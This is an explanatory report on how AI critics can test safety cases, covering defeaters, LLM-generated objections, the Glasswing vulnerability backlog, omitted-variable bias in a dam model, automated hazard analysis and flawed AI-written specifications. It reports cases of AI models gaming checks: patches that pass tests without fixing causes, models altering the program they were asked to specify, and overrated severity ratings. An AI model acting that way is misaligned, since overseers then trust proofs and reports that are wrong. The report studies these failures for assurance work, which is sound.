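A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. People who build such a case tend to look for support and overlook problems, so some methods require them to record objections, called defeaters, in the argument.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how objections, called defeaters, are handled in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases. A defeater may start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something missing here", which investigators later dismiss or sharpen into a specific claim with its own supporting argument. Anyone building or evaluating the case can attach a defeater to any part of it. In a safety case for a dam, for example, a defeater might challenge the claim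 that the river never exceeds 500 cubic metres a second, the evidence for that claim, because the gauge may read low in fast water, or the inference from the evidence, because thirty years without a major flood do not rule out a rare one.

A claim in the middle of the argument counts as true only if every claim beneath it does. An unresolved defeater leaves the part it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that rests on that part, up to the top claim. One unresolved doubt about the gauge would therefore leave the whole dam case incomplete.

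If investigation confirms a defeater, the team has to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or openly accept the defeater as a residual risk too small to matter. If they think it is a false alarm, they have to refute it, for instance with a second defeater that attacks the reasoning behind the first. Simply denying it is not enough, because that only restates the original claim. Resolved defeaters can stay in the file so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer.

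Developers of safety cases for advanced AI have started to use the method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) repeats the strict rule that a case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for one such case, some of which remain open. One of these is that the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is not robust, because the human scores used for comparison were noisy and the comparison reversed on two of five tasks. The document argues that open defeaters do not indicate that the case will fail, since the case relies mainly on other safeguards. That may be right, but the judgment then depends heavily on who is allowed to decide that a doubt is tolerable.

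### Language models that write defeaters

Finding defeaters takes experienced engineers a lot of time, so it is an obvious job for language models. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two safety cases that already had defeaters written by human analysts. One covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other covered a small drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples or other information about the system, and asked it to list every reason the claim might fail.

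In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, and did especially poorly on those about unstated assumptions. For example, one claim about the collider relied on monitoring a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, because a similar one could make the system wrongly permit the beam. GPT-3.5 did not generate this defeater. This weakness is worrying for the critique of world models, although GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

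For the drone, the model also proposed five plausible defeaters that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched ideas, but the experiment did not count them, so it gives a rough figure for recall and none for precision.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on a larger effort, in which three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a language model had generated for the collider's protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52 per cent of the defeaters gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5 per cent were beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while building safety cases and added about 32 per cent of its suggestions to them. Roughly 23 per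 cent of the defeaters in that study came only from the humans and 30 per cent only from the model, which supports using both.

Viger argues that a language model's mistakes are fairly harmless when its role is to raise objections, because a false objection creates needless doubt rather than false confidence. But needless doubt takes up reviewers' time, and reviewers often disagree about which objections are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed two experts' scores for the same set of objections, called defeaters. When the experts rated the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, they agreed on 42 of 75, slightly less often than chance would predict. Their agreement was only moderate even on the most favourable measure.

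Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating instead, and it reached an average score of 0.84 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it learned from the defeaters the experts had agreed on, and the ratings covered how specific and reasonable each objection was. Such a program can sort well-written reports from vague ones, but a referee also has to find out whether the objections are true.

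### Independence, access, money and power

The established practices are strong in different places.

| | HACMS red team | NASA IV&V | Assurance 2.0 | AI critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Professional attackers, separate from the developers | Separate organisation that picks its own targets and methods | Developers and outside evaluators both raise defeaters | Separate AI systems, possibly copies of one model |
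| Access | Everything, including source code and analysis results | Software products from every stage of development | The whole argument and its evidence | The whole submission, with recorded data and tools |
| Budget | Part of DARPA's programme | Mostly from outside the project | Depends on the project | Unsettled, with rewards for upheld reports |
| Power to stop a release | Not at issue, because the aircraft were research prototypes | Reports to decision makers | An open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported | An upheld flaw sends the documents back for repair |

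NASA's arrangement best protects reviewers from the people they review, because a project manager who dislikes their findings does not control their main budget. The reviewers' formal power looks smaller, because NASA's overview mentions reports to decision makers such as program managers but no right to halt a launch. Assurance 2.0 comes closest to an automatic stop, though a team under pressure can still accept a serious doubt as a residual risk.

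For AI critics, full access is the easiest of these features to copy, and the HACMS developers showed that it is practical even for military software. An automatic stop is riskier when machines write the objections. If every open doubt blocks the proof, a critic can delay a sound system for months by filing a thousand weak reports. If unexamined doubts don't count, the author benefits from leaving them unexamined. Either way, a lot depends on how fast someone can examine the reports.

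### When findings outrun repairs

Software security offers a large example of what happens after AI systems start reporting flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the findings for open-source programs. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings in the ledger marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's report on the same analysis, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger also held 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

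These figures somewhat overstate the backlog. Anthropic (2026) states that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported vulnerabilities by 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and found that only 217 of the 629 were marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also noted that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. VulnCheck found just 15 new fixes between its September and November reviews, while Anthropic's count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

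Even by Anthropic's figures, patching is falling behind reporting. By May the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 97, according to its dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). The patched share had doubled to 12 per cent by November, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Claude had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as real, a figure that includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this review, some at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives.

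The maintainers then have to judge whether each report is right. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, its developers rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, checks every finding and attaches evidence that others can reproduce. It says that 80 per cent of its 120 reports have led to fixes. The projects differ too much for a fair comparison, but the result fits the case for requiring reproducible evidence with each report.

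People keep using a program with known flaws while they wait for a backlog of patches, but a single false assumption can make a safety proof worthless. Until the flaw is fixed, whoever relies on the proof would have to stop using the system, narrow its permitted use, or knowingly run it without a guarantee. Some repairs, such as installing the screen that keeps debris out of the dam's gate, would also take far longer than a software patch.

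AI systems could speed up the repairs, but their repairs also need checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions, and both had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes to an attack, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. An author repairing the dam's model could likewise restore the proof by adding a new false assumption.

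## How can a critic show that a model leaves out something that matters?

An omitted variable is hard to demonstrate because the critic has to argue for something that is not in the model. If a dam's gate moves more slowly than the model predicts, comparing the predictions with the operating log reveals the error, but a missing cause can go undetected in that comparison. If the missing cause varies together with something the author recorded, the author's estimates will include some of its effect. The model can then fit past data well but fail when a new controller runs the dam differently.

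### How a missing cause distorts an estimate

Suppose the dam's author wants to know how much the water rises for each hour the gate is closed, and estimates this from the daily logs of the human operators who ran the gate before the AI controller. Let *x* be the hours of closure in a day, *y* the day's change in level in centimetres, and *z* the water that the upstream dam released that day, in units of 300,000 cubic metres. The true relation is

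*y* = *a* + 2*x* + 3*z* + *u*

where *a* is a constant and *u* stands for small random influences. Each hour of closure adds 2 centimetres because it holds back 200,000 cubic metres, and each unit of upstream release adds 3.

The logs contain *x* and *y* but not *z*. The operators used to phone the upstream dam, and they kept the gate closed for longer when little water was coming. On average, the upstream release was half a unit lower for every extra hour of closure. An author who fits a straight line to *x* and *y* therefore gets

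estimated effect of *x* = true effect of *x* + (effect of *z*) × (slope of *z* on *x*) = 2 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. It vanishes if *z* has no effect on *y*, or if *z* is unrelated to *x*.

The figure of 0.5 is correct for the period when operators ran the gate. When they closed it for an extra hour, the level ended up about half a centimetre higher on average. The AI controller does not phone anyone, so if it closes the gate for ten extra hours to save water for the summer, the model predicts a rise of 5 centimetres and the reservoir rises by 20. If the upstream release had been one unit lower for every extra hour of closure, the estimate would have been −1, and closing the gate would have appeared to lower the water.

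A missing variable can also matter without causing bias. If the operators had ignored the upstream dam, the author would have found the correct figure of 2. But the upstream releases would still cause rises that appear as random variation in the model, and a worst-case proof requires a limit on how large those rises can get.

### Why more data may not help

The release can be split into a part that follows the closures and a remainder *v* that does not, so that *z* = *g* − 0.5*x* + *v*, where *g* is a constant. Substituting this into the true relation gives

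*y* = (*a* + 3*g*) + 0.5*x* + (3*v* + *u*).

If all these quantities follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the days are independent of one another, the last bracket is random noise independent of *x*. The logs then look exactly like those of a different dam, where closure really adds 0.5 centimetres an hour and the random influences are somewhat larger. No test on the recorded *x* and *y* can distinguish the two dams, even with a thousand years of logs.

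*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone cannot refute the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), which estimates the effects of energy-efficiency measures, quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's maxim "no causes in, no causes out". In response, it includes every variable that theory suggests in its causal diagram, whether or not anyone has data on it. Developers of a world model could do the same, which would give critics a list of acknowledged gaps to attack.

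Non-Gaussian noise can leave clues about hidden factors. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) uses it to determine which of two variables causes the other when hidden factors affect both. If the upstream releases were usually small but occasionally huge, the points in the dam's logs would scatter unevenly around the fitted line. A critic could then show that the simple model is wrong, but not why, because the scatter would also be uneven if the gate worked differently at different depths.

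### Evidence that can settle the matter

An intervention provides the most direct evidence. Suppose the operators randomly choose 20 days out of 40 and close the gate for four extra hours on those days. Because the choice is random, the extra closures don't depend on upstream releases. The model predicts an average difference of 2 centimetres between the two groups of days, but the true difference is 8. If other influences give the daily change a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6, so 40 days are enough to detect the model's error.

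A critic usually cannot order such a test, but past records may contain something close to one. If the gate always closed for inspection on the first Monday of the month, whatever the upstream dam was doing, those closures are nearly as informative as random ones.

A new measurement takes less work. With the upstream dam's release records, the critic can fit *y* to both *x* and *z* and recover the true figures of 2 and 3. The referee only has to add a column and rerun the calculation. But the critic will only look for those records if it already suspects the dam matters.

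Data collected under different conditions can reveal a problem before anyone has identified a variable that might be missing. If the upstream dam was out of service for a year, *z* was zero every day and the logs for that year give a slope of 2. The physical effect of closing a gate should not quadruple for one year, so the referee can tell that either the model leaves something out or the gate itself changed.

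At a dam, known physics provides another check. By its specifications, the gate passes 200,000 cubic metres an hour at its usual setting, so closing it must hold that water back. An estimate of 0.5 centimetres contradicts the water balance on which the rest of the model depends. Models of human behaviour seldom have an independent figure like this for comparison.

### A language model that writes statistical tests

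*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) automates part of this work for statistical models. It gives the language model GPT-4 Turbo a description of a dataset and the program that defines the statistical model. GPT-4 Turbo then writes test statistics, which are short Python functions that each compute a number that might expose a mismatch. At the dam, one such number could be the difference in average rise between days of high and low upstream release, if the data include upstream release.

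The system then uses the statistical model to simulate many datasets and computes the same number for each. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the number is at least as large as in the real data. A tiny p-value means the model would rarely produce data like the real data in this respect.

Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If the model is correct and each of 24 independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 71 per cent. The system therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

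Li and colleagues tried this on artificial data about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. They generated radon levels from the floor where radon was measured and the uranium in the soil, then added two irrelevant columns with plausible names, "county" and "soil". The model under review used only uranium. The language model produced twenty critiques, and the statistical filter kept five. Four correctly identified the floor as the missing variable. The fifth correctly noted that the model failed to reproduce the range of radon levels, but gave no cause.

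For comparison, they gave a language model the program, the predictions and the data, and asked it to criticise the same model without any tests. It recommended generic extensions. Another language model, revising the radon model on this advice, often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones. The fifth critique from the filtered set had a similar effect, which suggests that a correct critique with no stated cause can lead to a bad revision.

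The filter's false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold when the model was correct. When Li and colleagues planted a discrepancy, the tailored tests found it more often than standard checks of the mean and variance. On real datasets, revisions based on the critiques beat the original human-designed models by more than two standard errors 82 per cent of the time.

The floor, however, was a column in the data. Many of the system's best tests split the data on a recorded column, such as basements against first floors, and such tests can't be run on a variable that was never recorded. In the Gaussian version of the dam, simulated logs would match the real ones on every statistic that uses only closures and levels. A low p-value also shows only that a discrepancy is unlikely to be due to chance. With enough data, even trivial discrepancies produce low p-values, so a referee still needs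 to know how large the effect is.

*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025), a later paper, includes prompts that ask a language model whether two variables might share a hidden cause outside the data, and what that cause's typical value and its correlation with each variable might be. Asked about gate closures and water levels, a language model might well suggest upstream releases. The critic could use the suggestion to decide which records to request, but it would not be a witness by itself.

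### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Even without the records, a critic can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. The bias formula gives an answer directly, but the answer depends on the units used. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) points out that this makes it hard, even for someone who knows the subject, to judge whether a given amount of hidden influence is large.

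Cinelli and Hazlett's widely used version replaces the units with shares of variation. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends it to cases where whole groups receive a treatment together. In the simple case of the dam,

size of bias = √(*A* × *B* / (1 − *B*)) × *s<sub>y</sub>* / *s<sub>x</sub>*

where *B* is the share of the variation in closures that the hidden factor explains, and *A* is the share it explains of the variation in level left over once closures are taken into account. The standard deviation of that leftover variation is *s<sub>y</sub>*, and that of closures is *s<sub>x</sub>*.

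Suppose that *s<sub>y</sub>* is 4 centimetres and *s<sub>x</sub>* is 2 hours, and that the safety proof holds as long as an hour of closure adds no more than 1 centimetre. The estimate is 0.5 centimetres per hour, so a bias of 0.5 could put the true effect at that limit. If *A* and *B* are equal, a bias of this size requires each to be about 0.22. Any hidden factor that explains at least 22 per cent of both threatens the proof. A factor with a weaker link to one would need a stronger link to the other to produce the same bias.

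The critic then has to name a plausible factor of this kind, and the author has to explain why none exists. If upstream releases explain half of the variation in closures and 56 per cent of the remaining variation in level, they are far above the threshold, and the formula returns the full bias of 1.5.

Analysts often judge plausibility by comparing the hidden factor with a recorded one. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) shows an estimate that would survive a hidden factor once or twice as strong as the recorded variable "female". This comparison can mislead. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that there is no general reason to expect bias from observed variables to indicate bias from unobserved ones. At the dam, for example, local rainfall may have had little influence on the operators while the phone calls had a great deal. Analysts can also define a hidden factor's relative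 importance in several ways, each of which leads to a different check. An author who could choose among them after seeing the results would be tempted to pick the most favorable, so the parties should agree on the measure before the review.

### Asking about causes systematically

Someone has to think of a possible cause before statistics can measure it. Safety engineers use structured questions to find possible causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in the chemical industry, a team divides a plant into sections called nodes and states how each should behave. The team then combines quantities such as flow and pressure with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to identify deviations. For each deviation, it records possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

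Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then diagram the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive. For each action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long. Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each case, such as a controller with an incorrect model of the system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that this can uncover losses in which every component works properly. A dam whose gate, gauge and controller all work can still flood if nobody accounted for water released upstream.

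| Prompt | Possible answer at the dam |
|---|---|
| HAZOP: more flow into the reservoir | The upstream dam makes an emergency release |
| HAZOP: less flow through the open gate | Debris blocks part of the gate |
| STPA: the gate opens too late | The gate takes two hours to open |
| STPA: the gate opens when that is harmful | People are on the riverbank downstream |
| STPA: the gate closes again too soon | The gauge reads low in fast water |

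The prompts make it harder to skip the question, though analysts still have to find the answers. How much the prompts cover depends on how the analysts drew the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI coding agents inside an AI company. They acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear intended behaviour.

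### Language models as hazard analysts

Both methods are slow and repetitive, so engineers have tried automating them with language models. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents drafted an ammonia plant study with 67 deviations and 72 scenarios, but no human HAZOP team had yet reviewed any of it.

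A HAZOP study's similarity to an expert's worksheet is a poor guide to its quality. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, produce complete studies from the same plant diagram. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid.

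Results for STPA are also mixed. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged that ChatGPT may be inadequate for STPA without human help. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking when they worked alone, and did not build on their own earlier answers.

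In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use ordinary software to structure the analysis. Their program creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the language model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, this method identified between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. The program ensures that every listed action is examined, but the language model also writes the list. If the model leaves out the upstream dam's operator, the program creates no slots for that operator's decisions.

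More recent models still tend to drop the details that make a hazard serious. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from the car industry in which a vehicle accelerates without a command, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. The models usually identified nearly everyone at risk, but the best score for connecting the event to its circumstances was 0.2 out of 1. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The scenario summary printed in the paper mentions the distance but not the hill, so the model may have had to come up with the hill on its own, as a critic looking for omitted variables would.

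The models were also poor at judging how serious each hazard was. They classed 15 per cent of the hazards that needed special safety requirements as needing none, and this rose to 41 per cent when Wu and colleagues told them to write out their reasoning first. A referee should therefore not rely on a critic's own severity rating.

These tools may also affect how their users look for hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an engineer who starts with an AI's analysis will spend most of the available time checking it and will tend to doubt any hazard the AI did not list. The argument is based on a mathematical model and earlier research on automation, not on a new experiment with safety engineers. A simple remedy is for people to write their own list of hazards first and then ask the AI what they missed.

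### Finding limitations that nobody stated

The critic of a world model, much like a reviewer of a scientific paper, reads a document written by someone with reasons to present the work favourably. *Tree-of-Concerns* (August 2026) describes a system that looks for limitations a paper's authors did not acknowledge. Five language-model sceptics work separately, one each on scope, methods, theory, reproducibility and fairness. A sceptic raises a concern and quotes evidence, an advocate replies on behalf of the paper, and the sceptic revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator decides whether the concern stands and may ask for narrower follow-ups. A final panel corrects categories and severity ratings.

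The developers used peer reviews and later citing papers to compile 1,905 limitations that 414 papers had not acknowledged. On 100 test papers, the system's top ten concerns covered 36.1 per cent of the known limitations, and 40.3 per cent of its concerns matched one. A single prompt asking one model to reason step by step covered almost as many, 32.6 per cent, but only 22.5 per cent of its concerns matched. The single prompt cost 8 cents a paper, compared with $2.40 for the system. The system's main advantage was therefore fewer apparent false alarms. Asking for another level of follow-ups raised coverage by only 1.3 points and cut the share of concerns that matched to 22.1 per cent.

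Many of the apparent false alarms were reasonable. The developers examined 100 concerns that matched nothing on the list and judged 67 of them valid or defensible. Of these, 40 were real limitations described more narrowly than on the list, and 27 were plausible problems that no reviewer had recorded. Another 20 repeated limitations already acknowledged in the paper, and 13 were wrong. If these proportions hold for all the unmatched concerns, about four-fifths of the system's output was valid or defensible. The developers acknowledge that judging their own system could bias the figures. Still, a referee who rejected every concern missing from a standard list would reject some good ones.

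The developers also examined 50 known limitations that every method had missed. They judged that finding 42 per cent of them required knowledge from outside the paper, often from later research. Another 30 per cent required combining several sections, and 28 per cent required subtle statistical reasoning. The system was given at most 12,000 characters of each paper, which may explain some of the misses, but a longer extract would not supply the outside knowledge. Similarly, a critic given only the author's submission for the dam would need maps or operators' records to confirm that there is another dam upstream.

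## How can a critic find faults in a safety specification?

A world model makes predictions, so measurements can expose its flaws. A safety specification only divides courses of events into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the standard for that division is what people want. Lahiri (2026) makes this point about software in *Intent Formalization*, writing that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is anything that reliably gives the right answer. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalisation" for translating what a user informally wants into statements a machine can check, and regards checking the translation as the main bottleneck.

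A critic can find many faults without consulting anyone, because they become obvious once the critic works out exactly what the specification permits.

### Four flaws

Let *A* be the set of courses of events that people would accept and *S* the set that the specification permits. Ideally the two sets are the same.

Suppose the dam's specification includes the rule "whenever the inflow exceeds 500 cubic metres a second, the gate is fully open". In the original world model, the inflow never exceeds 500, so every controller satisfies the rule, including one that never opens the gate. A rule that is true because its condition never occurs is called vacuous. A critic can detect a vacuous rule by replacing its conclusion with the opposite, in this case "the gate is not fully open". If the verifier can prove both versions of the rule, the condition never occurs. The result depends on the model as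 well as the rule, so the critic has to repeat the test whenever the author changes the model.

A specification is too weak if *S* contains something outside *A*. Suppose the controller also decides which houses to warn before a large release, and the specification requires every house on the warning list to be in the flood zone. The controller could satisfy this with an empty list and warn nobody. The specification should also require every house in the flood zone to be on the list. Lahiri reports the same mistake in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated test showed that an empty answer always satisfied it.

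A specification is too strong if it forbids something in *A*, and in the extreme case no system can satisfy it. Suppose one rule limits the release to 400 cubic metres a second, to protect the village, and another forbids the level from rising. When the river brings in 500 cubic metres a second, the reservoir gains at least 100, so every controller breaks at least one rule. This flaw is safer than the others because the verifier approves nothing. But an author who needs a proof will then relax one of the rules, and may choose the wrong one.

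In a mistranslation, the formal rule expresses something other than what people meant. Suppose the villagers want a siren to start between 10 and 30 minutes before the gate opens. The author writes that it must start within 10 minutes of the opening, or |*s* − *t*| ≤ 10, where *s* is the time the siren starts and *t* the time the gate opens. This rule is too weak, because it permits a siren that starts five minutes after the gate opens, and also too strong, because it forbids one that starts 15 minutes before.

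Both errors can also occur in one small contract, the usual form of specification for a piece of a program. A contract has a precondition, which lists the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which limits its outputs. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written contract for a program that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition requires only that a small letter become some capital letter, so the program may turn "a" into "Q". The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the program should handle. The verifier accepted the contract. An author can make a proof easier by writing a stricter precondition that excludes the difficult cases, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

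### Three tests

A critic who suspects that a specification is too weak looks for harmful behaviour that it permits. One method is to take a correct example and make it wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that should return the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is 1 when counting from zero. A postcondition that requires only that the returned position contain a 20 also accepts 3, so it is too weak. To show that a specification is too strong, the critic looks for acceptable behaviour that it forbids. For example, a precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before would reject this valid list.

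Agarwal and colleagues turned AI-written specifications into programs and ran them on test cases from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Some of the cases were "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break other people's solutions after those solutions passed the official tests. The hacks exposed flawed specifications that the official tests had missed, which is encouraging for using competitors as critics. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

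The second test is to alter the system and see whether the altered version, called a mutant, still satisfies the specification. At the original dam, one mutant waits until the level reaches 49.5 metres before opening the gate. The level then peaks at 49.68 metres, so the mutant passes and does no harm. Another mutant follows the original rule but also opens the gate fully every other hour, whatever the level. It passes too, because the extra releases only lower the reservoir, but each one sends a wave through the village. A mutant that passes may therefore point to a fault in the specification, but someone has to decide whether the altered behaviour matters.

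A critic should also be careful with mutants that fail verification, because the failure may have nothing to do with the specification. An earlier benchmark scores a specification by the share of mutants that fail. Misu and colleagues applied this score to the letter-swapping program with 33 mutants. The flawed contract scored 0.36 and an exact one 0.94. An empty contract, which every program should satisfy, scored 0.09 because the verifier failed on some mutants for unrelated reasons. In a larger sample, only 27 per cent of the failures occurred because a postcondition ruled out the mutant's behaviour. Most of the others were timeouts or problems elsewhere in the altered code. A referee should accept a mutant as evidence only if the verifier proves that the mutant satisfies or violates the specification.

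The third test, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggested for helping human auditors, is to find a case on which two candidate specifications disagree. In the siren example, a start 15 minutes before the opening satisfies one reading but not the other, and a villager can say whether it is acceptable without knowing any logic.

Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder that generates several candidate programs from a user's request, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs. Given a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should produce [2, 2]. If the user says no, the output should not contain duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the size of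 the effect suggests that people judge concrete cases much better than whole programs.

The method finds an ambiguity only if the candidate specifications differ on it. If every candidate specification for the dam ignores the village, no distinguishing case will reveal the omission.

### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Before AI systems wrote specifications, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, which they reported in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code, tested it under artificial network and disk faults, and spent more than eight months searching for errors in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers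 coordinate.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that any program was correct if the prover had crashed |
| Layer between the proved code and its surroundings | 11 | The proof assumed a reliable network, but the system used one that can lose or duplicate messages |
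| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The proofs seem to have worked for what they covered. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs reported in one year for four widely used, unverified systems. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the numbers do not measure the benefit of verification.

All 11 bugs in the connecting layer arose because the proved code's surroundings did not behave as the proof assumed. Most are flaws in the world model, as this report uses the term. In one, code generated from the proved part crashed because the proof did not account for limited memory.

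Only two of the bugs were in specifications, but bugs of this kind are the hardest to notice by running a system. Neither made the existing servers misbehave. One was in IronFleet's specification, which failed to require the server to ignore repeated requests, although the server did ignore them. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. If a client then asked it to add one to a counter and the network duplicated the message, the server could add two.

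The other was in a test program for a photo-sharing service. If a post indicated that a photo had been uploaded, the program was supposed to check that the photo existed. Instead, it repeated an earlier check that the post was not empty. The post had already passed that check, so the repeat could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that automates such sabotage by disabling random pieces of code and running the verifier again. It reproduced the IronFleet result, but only after someone specified which functions to alter. Even then it needed an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another. An AI critic that can read the code and guess what each part is for should need far fewer attempts.

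### Specifications written by AI

AI systems now produce specifications in bulk, and many of them would fail the tests above. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications of small Java programs that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote 95 per cent of them, and two older tools the rest. Some 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, so they did not constrain the program's output. Only 35.6 per cent passed at least three-quarters of the checks on correct outputs and at least three-quarters of the checks on wrong outputs. In another 840 cases, 5.6 per cent of the total, the language model had changed the program it was supposed to specify. A referee should therefore confirm that the proof is about the system the author submitted.

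Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate. It proposes many conditions and deletes those the verifier can refute. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulated. In 90.7 per cent of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so searching for proofs was enough to produce vacuous guarantees.

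Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for writing verified programs, and the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the results on one benchmark, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. As they point out, the method was never designed to prove general statements about outputs, so the mistake is treating the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. In their own system, every proof must refer to a separately written specification, yet 11 to 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. A simple check can establish that a specification exists and that the proof uses it, but not that the specification is right.

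An AI that writes a specification can also copy the system's mistakes into it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models written requirements, each paired with a program that did not meet it, and did not mention the errors. A faithful specification should make such a program fail verification. Each model wrote a well-formed specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs.

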